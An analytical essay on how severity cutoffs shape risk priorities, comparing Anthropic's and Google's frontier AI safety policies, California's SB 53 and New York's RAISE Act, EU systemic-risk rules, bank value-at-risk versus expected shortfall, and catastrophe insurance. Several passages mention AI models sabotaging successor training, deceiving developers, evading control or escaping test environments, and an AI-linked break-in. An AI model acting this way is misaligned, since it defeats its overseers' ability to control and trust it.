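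Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a review for the AI governance research centre GovAI, that the new policy drops the references to cyber operations without explanation. They suggest that Anthropic may now think such risks are unlikely to cause catastrophic harm. If so, a severity cutoff has removed a whole category of harm from the policy. Cyberattacks that cost a few billion dollars each could do a great deal of damage over a decade, even if no single attack destabilized global systems.

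Anthropic's policy no longer sets a level of cyber ability at which anything in particular must happen. The company must still address cyberattacks in its compliance documents where a law's definition of catastrophic risk covers them. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, also names cyberattacks alongside biological weapons as misuse that depends on a developer's safeguards and testing.

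Public goals are more specific for biological weapons, and outsiders can follow one mitigation from target to result. In February, Anthropic set a target of finding ways around its chemical and biological classifiers at least as well as all the participants in its public reward programme combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company met this goal in October, almost three months early, with an automated system that it compared against rewards programmes run between April and September.

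### Additional expected harm at severe scale

Version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) appeared on 17 April and was still the newest edition in late September, according to Rijo (2026), in *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI capability*. It is built around "critical capability levels", at which a model without safeguards could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. Google covers three kinds of misuse: cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats. For all three, the level depends on whether the model would lead to "additional expected harm at severe scale".

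The words "at severe scale" add a cutoff to expected harm. Google gives no figure for this cutoff, and it is unclear what has to be severe. Without those words, expected harm would seem to avoid the problem with cutoffs, because it counts harms of every size.

Suppose severe harm means at least $1 billion in losses. One model leads to 100,000 extra frauds a year, with an average loss of $19,000, for a total of $1.9 billion. Another raises the yearly chance of a $50 billion attack on a power grid by one percentage point, which adds $500 million in expected harm. Only the first model meets the threshold if it applies to total expected harm, and only the second meets it if it applies to each event, because the individual frauds are too small. The choice between these readings would therefore determine whether fraud prevention or grid security takes priority.

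For cyberattacks, the second reading fits better. Google's definition refers to help with "high impact cyber attacks", which would seem to exclude ordinary fraud, however much of it there is. The second reading also fits better for CBRN threats. Severity there is clearly a property of the attack, since Google has also defined a lower level for attacks that could cause "significant but not severe" harm.

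A model reaches Google's manipulation level if it can systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings "over the course of interactions". One conversation is unlikely to do severe harm, so the harm would normally have to come from many people or many conversations, and Google has no rule that it must come from a single incident. Many small harms could therefore meet the severity wording for manipulation, but probably not the nearly identical wording for cyberattacks.

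### What Google does at each level

When Google DeepMind (2025) introduced the previous version of its framework, it wrote that the framework was designed to address risks "in proportion to their severity". Yet Google DeepMind recommends the same protection against theft, Security Level 2+, for all three kinds of misuse, and gives a different reason for each. CBRN attacks are hard to defend against, but the people a model would help most are unlikely to be able to steal it. Well-resourced states might want a model that is good at cyberattacks, but automated defences can improve in response, and stronger security would slow innovation. Manipulation does harm more slowly, and society has ways to resist it.

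These factors are worth considering, and a severity cutoff would leave them all out. Defences and the speed of harm affect how much damage a stolen model would do, and any comparison of mitigations should include the cost of security. OpenAI treated slow harm as a reason to exclude a risk from its framework, whereas Google keeps manipulation in and uses its slowness to argue against more expensive security. Google's approach seems better, since slow harms can still add up to large ones. But Google publishes no estimates for any of these factors, so readers can't tell whether its reasoning supports Level 2+ or Level 3.

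The lower CBRN level, which Google calls a "tracked capability level," gives some weight to attacks below the severe cutoff, and Google promises a proportionate response. The framework has no such level for cyberattacks or manipulation. A model that made moderately damaging cyberattacks much more common might trigger nothing specific in the framework, while one that did the same for moderately damaging chemical attacks would trigger a risk assessment and safeguards. Google says it may add more of these levels as its analysis develops.

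Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), on a model from October, has the same structure. Google assessed Argon against the critical level in all three areas, but against a lower level only for CBRN. The report gives manipulation about 15 pages, more than either of the other two areas, but its chapter on misuse safeguards has separate sections only for cybersecurity and CBRN. This is not necessarily an oversight, because the framework requires tailored safeguards only when a model reaches a level.

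### Additional to what?

Another problem is that Google measures "additional" harm against a world without generative AI. This baseline is demanding because a model can reach a critical level even if five competitors already offer the same ability.

Google may also consider what is already available when it decides whether to release a model. It reasons that if other public models are similarly capable and have few safeguards, another one probably adds little risk. This is true of each release taken separately. Suppose, though, that six companies release equally dangerous models within a year and users can switch freely between them. The first release might account for nearly all the extra harm, and each of the other five companies could correctly report that it had added almost none. Removing any one model would then achieve little, but better safeguards on all six might prevent most of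 the harm, which ranking mitigations company by company would miss.

Anthropic handles a similar problem with more procedure. Williams and Freund explain that if Anthropic relies partly on such a comparison when deciding to go ahead, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the risk report. This requirement makes them accountable for the calculation without changing it.

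### What outsiders can check

Thresholds described in words can cover harms that are hard to quantify. One of Anthropic's thresholds concerns AI systems that could use sabotage to make a later global catastrophe much more likely, in a way that nobody could undo. An AI that secretly corrupted the training of its successor might kill nobody for years, so catching it would earn no credit under a rule that counted only harms of at least 50 deaths. Precise thresholds can also backfire. Williams and Freund report Anthropic's argument that its old policy gave the company a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so would have triggered very expensive safeguards or even a pause.

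Because of this flexibility, two careful people can read the same finding very differently. Since February, Anthropic has committed to publishing a risk report every three to six months. *Risk Report* (2026), from August, argues that "expected harm from known misalignment is low", which is the right quantity to discuss. Its other headline claims are that hidden, severe and pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely" and that safeguards are "somewhat likely" to prevent catastrophic harm from it. A reader who takes these phrases to mean 1% and 80% gets a 0.2% chance that such misalignment exists and the safeguards fail. Another who takes them to mean 5% and 60% gets 2%. That tenfold difference could easily decide whether more monitoring should come before a mitigation such as better biological classifiers.

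The outside experts who examined a Google DeepMind safety case had to supply their own definition of "severe harm". A GovAI researcher's review of the current framework, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, objects that Google does not explain how significant harm differs from severe harm. The review also criticizes the framework for relying on internal judgement and for not specifying who can block a release.

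Numbers alone would not fix this. Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research already includes several. A model meets it if it can replace all the company's researchers and research engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI progress doubles, for reasons that plausibly include automation, so that one year brings as much progress as two would have. In Anthropic's example, progress that would normally multiply effective computing power by 9 in a year would multiply it by about 81. Between April and July, Anthropic made the second condition harder to meet by also requiring twice the fastest rate of progress it had seen over at least three generations of models without much help from AI.

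On 10 November 2026, Anthropic told investors that it had met this threshold, based on what it expected from future models. In a document from the day before, the company had said that its newest released model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner (2026) compares the two statements in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* and notes that both can be true, because one is about a single model and the other about the company's overall progress. Although the threshold is numerical, nobody outside Anthropic has the data to check either statement.

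Anthropic's largest recent precaution did not depend on a published severity figure. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that on 30 November the company announced a pause in the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up. Version 3.0 of its policy had dropped the earlier commitment to pause, though Anthropic clarified in April that it could still pause whenever it saw fit. The policy therefore permitted this strong response but did not require any response.

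The most useful missing number for ranking mitigations is probably the size of harm Google means by "severe", which is also the number it could supply most easily. If Google published it and said whether it adds small harms together, outsiders could apply their own estimates of frequency and check whether the same safeguards still came first. Google could still use its own judgement about defences, speed and cost.

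## California and New York: fifty deaths or a billion dollars

California's SB 53, enacted on 29 September 2025, builds most of its duties around the term "catastrophic risk". The full text is in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in an online archive of AI laws. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work on a frontier model will materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage to, or loss of, property. The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model does at least one of the following:

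- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- acts with no meaningful human oversight in a way that is a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it
- evades the control of its developer or user

"Fifty deaths" is therefore shorthand, since exactly 50 deaths would not meet the definition but 51 serious injuries would. OpenAI's compliance document mentions only fatalities, so 20 deaths and 40 serious injuries would meet the law's definition but not the company's. The law also excludes risks from information already available to the public in similar form and from lawful activity of the federal government.

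The listed causes may limit the law's scope more than the death and dollar thresholds do. If criminals closely direct a model throughout a cyberattack, the model has human oversight, so even a $5 billion loss might fall outside the definition.

The single-incident rule probably applies to deaths as well as property damage, although a very literal reading would limit it to property damage. The list of causes is attached to the words "single incident", so on the literal reading deaths would need no listed cause, which legislators can hardly have intended. New York's RAISE Act, as set out in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), repeats California's definition almost word for word and takes effect on 1 January 2027. The law firm Cooley's summary, *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), treats the rule as applying to harm in general.

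### From 100 people to 50

In July 2025, the California bill set its casualty threshold at more than 100 people, but it was broader in other ways. *SB 53* (2025), an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection for a hearing that month, shows that harm could come from "a single incident, scheme, or course of conduct". The bill also covered models that merely assisted in a cyberattack. By September, legislators had halved the casualty threshold, deleted schemes and courses of conduct, and limited cyberattacks to those without meaningful human oversight.

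The committee's second *SB 53* analysis (2025) lists 13 ways in which legislators narrowed the bill to address opponents' concerns. They tightened definitions, dropped independent audits and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The list doesn't mention the change in the law's best-known figure, from 100 people to 50. Unlike most of the changes, this one made the bill stricter, and legislators apparently gave no reason for it.

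New York's RAISE Act also started with a cutoff of 100. An earlier text, published by the New York State Senate, defined "critical harm" as death or serious injury to 100 or more people, or at least $1 billion in damages. The harm also had to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Governor Hochul approved the bill in December 2025 on the condition that legislators bring it closer to California's law, according to the law firm Davis Polk. She signed the resulting amendment on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. New York's cutoff of 50 therefore seems to come from California's, which has no published derivation.

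### What the line controls

Both laws place their main duties on large developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These companies must publish and follow a catastrophic risk framework that covers their capability thresholds, safeguards and use of outside assessors. When they release a new model, they must summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk. They must also report to the state, normally every three months, on the risk from internal use of their models. The laws also forbid misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

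Neither law sets an acceptable level of risk or requires a particular safeguard. Anterola and colleagues note that California penalizes a developer for failing to follow its own framework, not for missing a standard that all companies share. A company can therefore obey the law and still rank its mitigations by expected harm. The cutoff affects priorities indirectly, because staff have to document the risks above it and can leave out the rest.

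Developers must report four kinds of "critical safety incident", and only one of them, harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about, requires casualties or losses above the cutoff. A single death or injury is enough if it results from loss of control of a model, or from someone stealing or tampering with its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Developers must also report a model that deceives them to get around their controls, even if nobody is hurt, but only if this happens outside tests designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a material increase in catastrophic risk. Reports are due within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. Both states require disclosure within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life.

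The July draft would have required developers to report more of these early warnings. It covered any unauthorized access to a model's weights, and loss of control that damaged only property. Under the final text, a developer whose frontier model was stolen would not have to report it under the theft provision until someone was hurt. OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face would also fall outside the loss-of-control provision, since the company mentioned no injuries, though it might still count as deception.

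### One large attack or 10,000 small ones

Suppose that AI models, acting without human oversight, carry out one cyberattack that costs $1.1 billion and 10,000 others that cost $1 million each. Only the large attack meets the definition of catastrophe, even though the small ones do about nine times as much damage in total. Each small attack causes just a thousandth of the $1 billion in damage that the definition requires.

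Suppose the large attack has a 10% chance of happening in any year, while the small ones happen every year. Halving the chance of the large attack avoids $55 million a year in expected losses. Preventing just 1% of the small attacks avoids $100 million, but doesn't reduce any risk that the framework has to cover. A company that used the legal threshold to choose between these mitigations would pick the worse one. The small attacks are probably the more typical problem. In Anterola and colleagues' model, most AI-enabled cyber harm comes from low-value attacks, though they describe this split as a modelling choice.

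Under the wording that legislators deleted, a prosecutor could have called all 10,000 attacks a single scheme if one gang had launched them. A court might still treat them as one incident, a word that SB 53 does not define on its own, but a company could cite the deletion as evidence that legislators meant to exclude such attacks.

### Fifty-one deaths at once, or 500 apart

A chemical weapon attack that kills 51 people meets the definition if a model gave expert-level help. Suppose that over the same year 500 people also die in separate cases linked to chatbot use, mostly by suicide. Each case falls far below the death threshold. Dropping the single-incident rule would not be enough to include them, because encouraging a suicide is not on the list of causes unless a court regards it as murder or assault. A single death might not require an incident report either, since a chatbot that gives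 terrible advice has not obviously escaped human control.

If the chemical attack happens once in 20 years, it kills about 2.6 people a year on average. Many of the 500 people might have died without a chatbot. If chatbots caused only a tenth of those deaths, a safeguard that prevented 6% of these 50 would save three lives a year, slightly more than preventing every such attack would.

*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour et al., 2025) includes chatbots that encourage self-harm among the dangers a threshold should address, and cites a reported suicide. But its proposed threshold for this category refers to illegal content, "large-scale physical violence" and human rights violations, so it isn't clear that 500 separate suicides would cross it either.

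Other laws may deal with these deaths, and New York's act expressly leaves duties under other laws in place.

### The price of a casualty

A cutoff that can be met by either casualties or dollar damage implies an exchange rate between lives and money. That rate is $20 million per casualty under the state laws and about $100 million under OpenAI's higher cutoff.

The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), with figures updated in March 2026, sets the value of a statistical life at $14.2 million for 2025. This value reflects what people will pay for small reductions in risk. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,420 to avoid a one-in-10,000 chance of death, together they would pay $14.2 million to prevent one expected death.

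| Line | Casualties | Money | Implied value per casualty | Multiple of the official value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, July 2025 draft | more than 100 | more than $1 billion | $10 million | 0.7 |
| RAISE, earlier text | 100 or more | at least $1 billion | $10 million | 0.7 |
| SB 53 and RAISE, current | more than 50 | more than $1 billion | $20 million | 1.4 |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | 2,000 (assumed) | $200 billion (assumed) | $100 million | 7.0 |

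When the multiple is below 1, economic harm meets the cutoff more easily than lethal harm of the same official value. Under California's July draft, an event that killed 90 people, a loss of $1.28 billion at the official rate, would not have counted, while a $1.01 billion theft would have. When the multiple is above 1, lethal harm meets the cutoff more easily. Under the final law, an event that kills 60 people, a loss of $852 million, counts, while a $950 million theft does not. Legislators reversed the bias, perhaps unintentionally, when they halved the casualty figure.

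OpenAI's cutoff gives much more weight to deaths relative to economic damage. An attack that kills 2,000 people meets the cutoff, though the official rate values those deaths at about $28 billion, while a cyberattack that costs $150 billion doesn't. Anyone who ranked mitigations by this cutoff would favour biological safeguards over cyber ones far more strongly than the Department of Transportation's figure would justify. One can defend that preference, since mass deaths may damage a society in ways that the value of a statistical life leaves out. But somebody should make that argument openly instead of leaving the preference implicit in two round numbers.

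California's rate also treats a serious injury as equal to a death. If an injury is worth a tenth as much, 51 injuries come to about $72 million at the official rate, yet they meet the threshold and a $900 million theft does not. The threshold also joins its two tests with "or", so casualties and property damage are not added together. An incident that kills 40 people and destroys $800 million of property does $1.37 billion of harm at the official rate but meets neither test.

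The comparison will change over time because the legal definition has no adjustment for inflation. The official value of a statistical life rose from $9.1 million in 2012 to $14.2 million in 2025, or about 3.5% a year. If it keeps rising at that pace, it will pass California's $20 million per death in about 2035, and the law will then favour economic harms over deaths.

### Europe's definition without a count

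The European Union's AI Act defines systemic risk without a casualty figure or a sum of money. The risk must be specific to the most capable general-purpose models, have a significant impact on the EU market, and be able to spread at scale through the products and services that depend on the models. The impact can come from the models' reach, or from actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

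The Act does use numbers to decide which models need attention. The criteria that Raman and colleagues list include a model's size, its number of registered users, and whether at least 10,000 businesses will have access to it. These figures measure exposure, which matters most for harms that are individually small but happen very often.

Both the 10,000 small cyberattacks and the 500 separate deaths could therefore qualify as systemic risks in Europe, but the definition doesn't settle whether they do. A company could argue that 500 deaths among hundreds of millions of users are not significant, and a regulator who disagreed would have no figure to cite.

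### What a number is good for

With a numeric cutoff, companies know how much harm the law covers and have less to write up than if they had to address every possible harm. An attorney general can also enforce the law more easily by comparing a published framework with a fixed definition. In AGORA's copy of SB 53, the legislature asks for standardized, objective reporting without burdening smaller companies behind the frontier.

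SB 53 also requires California's Department of Technology to review each year the definitions that determine which models and developers the law covers. The law favours simple definitions that companies can apply in advance and outsiders can verify. Because the review is limited to these definitions, it could update the computing and revenue thresholds without changing the severity line.

The severity line only partly meets these tests. Casualties can be counted after an event, but a company has to decide beforehand whether a risk is "foreseeable and material", and neither law attaches a probability to those words. Suppose a model adds one in 10,000 to the yearly chance of an attack that would kill 1,000 people. The attack is clearly severe enough, but two competent lawyers could disagree about whether the risk is material. Most of the disagreement about AI is about likelihood, which both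 laws leave vague.

A casualty cutoff that also determined liability could reverse the usual bias toward preventing larger harms. Neither state's law protects developers from lawsuits over harms above the cutoff. But if a legislature offered that protection in return for publishing a safety framework, a company could owe damages for an accident that killed 40 people and nothing for one that killed 60. The company would then save money by preventing the smaller accident but not the larger one.

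Raman and colleagues argue that thresholds should cover the "compounding harms from small-scale or less severe risks" as well as single catastrophes. They widened their proposal to include such harms between November 2024 and February 2025, after workshops with outside experts. They also recommend replacing a single cutoff with severity bands, such as 0–10 deaths and 11–100 deaths. They suggest that restricting certain uses may work better against compounding harms than halting a model's development.

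Graded bands would give some weight to an event with 45 deaths, but they would not add up 500 events with one death each. Some of the proposed thresholds are also too vague for a statute. One refers to AI systems that can displace "a substantial number of jobs" without adequate support for the people affected, and a company could dispute that wording for years. Raman and colleagues themselves want thresholds specific enough for different evaluators to reach the same answer, which is much of the argument for using a number.

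A numerical threshold doesn't have to apply only to single incidents, however. A legislature could keep the current threshold and add a yearly one, such as 500 deaths or $10 billion in losses linked to the same model within 12 months. Companies would have just as much notice of what the law covers. Attribution would be harder because investigators would have to decide how far a model had contributed in hundreds of separate cases instead of one. That difficulty is a better argument for the single-incident rule than any suggestion that scattered deaths matter less.

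## Banks: from value at risk to expected shortfall

Banks have long used value at risk, a measure that works much like a severity cutoff. It is the loss that a bank will exceed only with a set probability over a set period. If a trading desk has a one-day value at risk of $10 million at the 99% level, it should lose more than $10 million on about one trading day in 100.

Like a severity cutoff, value at risk uses one point on the exceedance curve, but the analyst fixes the frequency and looks up the size. Keeping the desk's value at risk below $10 million is therefore the same as allowing at most a 1% chance of losing more than that. Value at risk doesn't measure how far losses could exceed that amount. A desk with a value at risk of $10 million might lose $11 million or $11 billion on its one bad day in 100.

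### Two loans

Suppose a loan has a 4% chance of losing 100 and otherwise loses nothing. Its value at risk at the 95% level is 0, because the chance of any loss is below 5%. A second, independent loan of the same kind also has a value at risk of 0. But a bank that holds both has a 7.84% chance of losing something (1 − 0.96²) and only a 0.16% chance of losing 200, so its value at risk is 100, even though the values at risk of the separate loans add up to 0.

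The average loss over the worst 5% of outcomes handles diversification better. One loan loses 100 in 4 of those 5 percentage points and nothing in the other, so its average is 80. The pair loses 200 in 0.16 points and 100 in the remaining 4.84, so its average is about 103. That is well below 160, the sum of the two loans' separate averages, as it should be, since the loans rarely fail together.

This can rank risks in the wrong order. For example, a bank with 200 to lend can lend it all to one borrower or split it among several. Each borrower has a 4% chance of repaying nothing, independent of the others.

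| Borrowers | Expected loss | Value at risk (95%) | Tail average (worst 5%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, owing 200 | 8 | 0 | 160 |
| 2, owing 100 each | 8 | 100 | 103 |
| 100, owing 2 each | 8 | 14 | 17 |

Lending everything to one borrower is the best of the three options by value at risk but the worst by the tail average. Lending to a hundred borrowers has the lowest tail average. Expected loss is the same for all three, which is why banks want some measure of the tail.

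Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999), in *Coherent Measures of Risk*, set out four properties that a measure of risk should have. A portfolio that loses more in every outcome should have a higher risk. Adding a sum of safe cash should reduce the risk by that sum. Doubling a portfolio should double its risk. Finally, the risk of two portfolios together should be no greater than the sum of their separate risks. Value at risk fails the last test, as the loans show, and the tail average passes all four. (The doubling rule is less obvious for disasters than for portfolios. Someone who thinks that a million deaths are more than a thousand times as bad as a thousand deaths would reject it.)

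### Why the worst states go uninsured

The discussion so far has taken portfolios as given. *Value-at-Risk-Based Risk Management* (Basak and Shapiro, 2001) studies which portfolio an investor would choose under a limit on value at risk. The investor is risk-averse, maximizes expected utility from wealth at a final date, and must keep the probability of ending below a given floor within a set limit.

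In an invented example of this mechanism, an investor starts with 100 and faces a 1% chance of a middling crash and a 1% chance of a severe one. A contract that pays 1 in the middling crash costs 0.02, while one that pays 1 in the severe crash costs 0.05. The two crashes are equally likely, but money is scarcer in the severe one, so people pay more in advance to receive money then. With no limit, an investor with logarithmic utility (one of the paper's cases) would choose to have 50 left after the middling crash and 20 after the severe one.

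Now a regulator allows at most a 1% chance of finishing below 90, so the investor has to raise the outcome to 90 in only one of the two crashes. This costs 40 × 0.02, or 0.80, in the middling crash and 70 × 0.05, or 3.50, in the severe crash, where the gap is wider and each unit of insurance costs more. The investor therefore insures against the middling crash and pays for this partly by finishing with less in the severe crash.

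| Limit | Wealth in normal times | Middling crash | Severe crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 105.4 | 50 | 20 |
| At most a 1% chance of finishing below 90 | 104.5 | 90 | 19.8 |
| Cost of insuring all remaining shortfalls below 90 is at most 2 | 102.9 | 90 | 50 |

Basak and Shapiro prove the general version. The investor fully insures against intermediate losses and leaves the worst states uninsured, and the total probability of those states is exactly what the limit permits. The investor's tastes and starting wealth don't affect which states are left uninsured. Large losses become rare, but when one happens it is larger than it would have been without the limit.

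The last row of the table is a version of Basak and Shapiro's alternative, a limit on the expected size of losses (weighted by what it costs to insure against them). An investor under this limit also partly insures against the severe crash. Basak and Shapiro found that in many realistic settings, losses in the worst states were two to ten times as large under the value-at-risk limit as under their alternative, though this ratio depends a good deal on how tight the alternative limit is. In the same cases, the value-at-risk limit increased the worst losses by only 1% to 10% compared with having no limit at all, according to a note under the paper's table of results.

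The limit can also encourage gambling. When the final date is near and it is unclear whether the investor will finish above the floor, the investor holds more stocks than someone with no limit would. This is because a rise in stock prices could satisfy the rule, and a large shortfall counts the same as a small one.

The proof needs strong assumptions. The investor trades continuously and without cost, can buy a payout tied to any particular outcome at a known price, and faces the limit only once, on the final date. The result about expected losses also requires a standard form of risk aversion, prices that move smoothly, a constant interest rate and a constant reward for risk. *Value-at-risk-based risk management in a jump-diffusion model* lets prices jump. The investor then insures against more of the bad outcomes, which eases the problem but doesn't remove the logic behind it.

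### From an investor to a safety budget

A company with a limit on how often it may cause more than 50 deaths resembles this investor in some ways. It might face two kinds of accident, one that kills 100 people and one that kills 100,000, each with a 1% chance of happening in a year. If the limit allows roughly a 1% chance per year of more than 50 deaths, the company can meet it by eliminating either kind, so it will eliminate whichever is cheaper to prevent.

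In a financial market, the worst outcomes are the most expensive to insure against, for reasons that don't depend on the particular investor. This is not generally true of accidents and their prevention. If a cheap lock on a laboratory freezer prevents an accident that would kill 100,000 people, the company will fit the lock, and the limit will have led to the better choice. The result applies to safety only where the worst accidents are also the most expensive to prevent, which is plausible for many of them but needs checking case by case.

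The result also requires that the company can move money freely between mitigations. If its budget is fixed and the limit forces it to spend more on the smaller accident, it may spend less on the larger one than it would have with no rule. If the limit brings in new money, the larger accident gets no extra spending. Mitigations that work on both accidents, which have no equivalent among an investor's contracts, weaken the result further. For example, a monitoring system that catches an AI model leaving its test environment is useful whether the escape would have cost a million dollars or a hundred billion.

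The investor in Basak and Shapiro's model bears every loss personally, and so keeps some protection in the worst states. The problem is worse for safety because a company that can go bankrupt doesn't pay for most of a disaster that kills 100,000 people, and may have little reason of its own to protect anyone beyond what the rule requires.

The weaker claim, that a limit on frequency gives no reason to spend on the worst events once the limit is met, therefore requires hardly any assumptions. The stronger claim, that such a limit leaves people less protected than no limit would, depends on most of the paper's assumptions, and even with them the effect is modest.

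### The Basel Committee changes its measure

Since 1998, the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international standards for banks, had let large banks use value at risk to decide how much capital to hold against trading losses. After the financial crisis, its consultation paper *Fundamental review of the trading book* (2013) proposed replacing value at risk at the 99% level with the tail average, which bankers call expected shortfall, at the 97.5% level. The main reason was that value at risk misses tail risk. The committee also wrote that the old ten-day calculation had "incentivised banks to take on tail risk", which is close to Basak and Shapiro's complaint.

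Moving from 99% to 97.5% looks like a loosening, but it was meant to keep the overall level of strictness about the same. For losses that follow a normal distribution, the value at risk at 99% is 2.33 standard deviations and the expected shortfall at 97.5% is 2.34. The two separate when the tail is heavy. If losses follow the power law from the first section, their ratio is

a/(a−1) × 0.4^(1/a).

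With an exponent of 3, expected shortfall is about 11% higher than value at risk. With an exponent of 2 it is 26% higher, and with an exponent of 1.2 it is 2.8 times as high. Under the new measure, banks therefore need little extra capital for ordinary risks and much more for risks where extreme losses matter most. Expected shortfall, like expected harm, is infinite when the exponent is 1 or below.

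Expected shortfall still contains a cutoff, because it ignores everything outside the worst 2.5% of outcomes. Ranking the four mitigations from the first section by how much they reduce average deaths in the worst 2.5% of years puts D first and C second, as ranking by expected deaths did. But A, which prevents the frequent small accidents, falls from third to last, since most of the lives it saves are in ordinary years. A bank has good reason to accept this, because its income covers ordinary losses and its capital is for bad years, but nothing comparable makes up for deaths in ordinary years.

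The committee also proposed calibrating expected shortfall to a period of severe market stress. For securitized products, which bundle many loans together, it refused to accept banks' own models at all. Prices of some complex credit products had barely moved before the crisis, so a model fitted to that history would have had very few large losses to average.

### A standard still waiting for its banks

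The Basel Committee adopted the shift from value at risk to expected shortfall in January 2016. Its revised standard of January 2019, *Minimum capital requirements for market risk*, kept expected shortfall central to the approach for banks that use their own models. Seven years later, adoption is uneven.

In the United States, regulators proposed in March 2026 to replace value at risk with a measure based on expected shortfall, according to the law firm Orrick (2026). Banks would use a standardized method by default. They could use their own models only with supervisors' approval for each trading desk, according to another law firm, Simpson Thacher (2026). The Federal Reserve scheduled its vote on the final rules for 10 December 2026 (Gayed, 2026, *The Fed Votes Thursday on Bank Capital*).

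The European Union had already postponed its version twice when the Commission adopted another set of changes in June 2026. Reuters' *EU delays bank risk capital framework by three years, awaiting US, standards* (2026) describes this as a delay until the end of 2029. The European Commission's *Commission adopts temporary adjustments to Basel III Market Risk Rules* describes it slightly differently, as an amended version that starts in January 2027 with a multiplier that cancels any resulting increase in a bank's capital requirements. The European Parliament and national governments had up to six months to object.

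UBS and the Bank of Montreal are among the banks already under the new rules, but *Already under FRTB, some banks hope for modelling reprieve* (Wood, 2026) reports that both chose the standardized method. The EU's temporary relief has also done little to encourage banks to use their own models, according to *Permanent FRTB reforms seen as vital for IMA adoption* (Bautzer, 2026). The standardized method applies fixed weights to a bank's positions. The Basel Committee planned to derive those weights from expected shortfall, so the measure still has some influence, but a bank that uses them doesn't estimate its own tail losses.

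None of this is evidence that value at risk was the better measure. The reasons the Commission gives are about competition with foreign banks.

### The case for value at risk: it can be tested

A supervisor can check value at risk by counting the days on which losses exceed it. If a bank's 99% figure is right, that should happen on about 2.5 days in a year of 250 trading days. If days are independent, ten or more would occur by chance in only about one year in 4,000, so the model of a bank with ten is almost certainly wrong. Expected shortfall is harder to test because the sizes of the losses matter, and only about six of the 250 days fall in the worst 2.5%. When regulators proposed expected shortfall, they wanted to keep testing banks with value at risk, which looked odd to some, according to *In-depth introduction*, a Risk.net explainer.

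*Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2011) examines which quantities are elicitable, meaning that some scoring rule rewards the correct forecast. Value at risk is elicitable. If a forecaster gets 99 penalty points for each dollar by which the loss exceeds the forecast, and 1 for each dollar by which it falls short, the average penalty is lowest when the forecast is the 99% value at risk.

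Gneiting showed that expected shortfall has no such rule, as a small example illustrates. Desk A loses 2 every day. Desk B loses 4 on a quarter of days and nothing on the rest. Both desks lose an average of 2 over their worst half of days, so a proper scoring rule would make 2 the best forecast for each. Now suppose a coin toss decides each day which desk's loss counts. Any forecast's expected score is then the average of its expected scores for the two desks, so 2 must still be the best forecast. But the average loss over the worst half of days is now 2.5, so no scoring rule can make the correct forecast the best one in all three cases.

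Some people saw this as a serious objection to the Basel Committee's choice. Fissler and Ziegel (2016), in *Higher order elicitability and Osband's principle*, largely answered it by proving that a rule exists for scoring forecasts of value at risk and expected shortfall together. In the example, the two desks have the same tail average but different values at risk at the 50% level (2 for A and 0 for B), so their pairs of forecasts differ and the contradiction disappears. A bank that reports both numbers can have them scored jointly, though it will still have few extreme losses to score them on.

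Defenders of value at risk also point out that it is less sensitive to extreme estimates. If the worst day in a sample of 250 cost $50 million instead of $10 million, the estimated expected shortfall, which averages the worst 2.5% of days, would rise by $6.4 million. The 99% value at risk, which depends on the second- and third-worst days, would not change. The Basel Committee claimed nearly the reverse, that expected shortfall at 97.5% would usually give more stable results and often be less sensitive to outliers. Both claims can be true, because averaging about six days smooths out small chance differences in the losses ranked near the 99% point, but one enormous loss can still raise the average without limit.

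The strength of this defence for an AI severity cutoff depends on the number of observations. A bank gets 250 a year, and its supervisor expects 2.5 of them to cross the cutoff. If AI incidents with more than 50 deaths happened once in 100 years, it would take 250 years to expect that many crossings, so a stated frequency for such incidents is nearly as hard to test as a tail average. A company could get closer to the banks' position by forecasting how many much smaller incidents it will have each year and then counting them. Inaccurate forecasts would be a reason to distrust its estimate for incidents with more than 50 deaths, though accurate ones wouldn't validate it.

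## Catastrophe insurance: pricing each layer of loss

A bank can check its forecasts against 250 trading days a year, but a property insurer may wait a century for the hurricane or earthquake that matters most. Insurers used to estimate catastrophe losses from 5 to 25 years of past claims. Hurricane Andrew did much to convince them that this was far too little history, according to the American Academy of Actuaries' *Uses of Catastrophe Model Output* (2018). The storm cost $15.5 billion in 1992 and caused nine insurers to fail. A few hours after it struck Florida, a modelling firm estimated the loss at $13 billion.

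Insurers now simulate years they can't observe, and use the results to price separate layers of loss. These layers run from the smallest losses up to a level well below the largest possible ones.

### From simulated storms to a loss table

A catastrophe model works in four stages. The first generates thousands of possible events, such as hurricanes, each with a yearly frequency. The second calculates how intense each event would be at every insured building, and the third estimates the damage as a share of the building's value. The fourth applies the policy's terms. If a storm does 30% damage to a $400,000 house with a $10,000 deductible, the owner pays the first $10,000 and the insurer pays the remaining $110,000.

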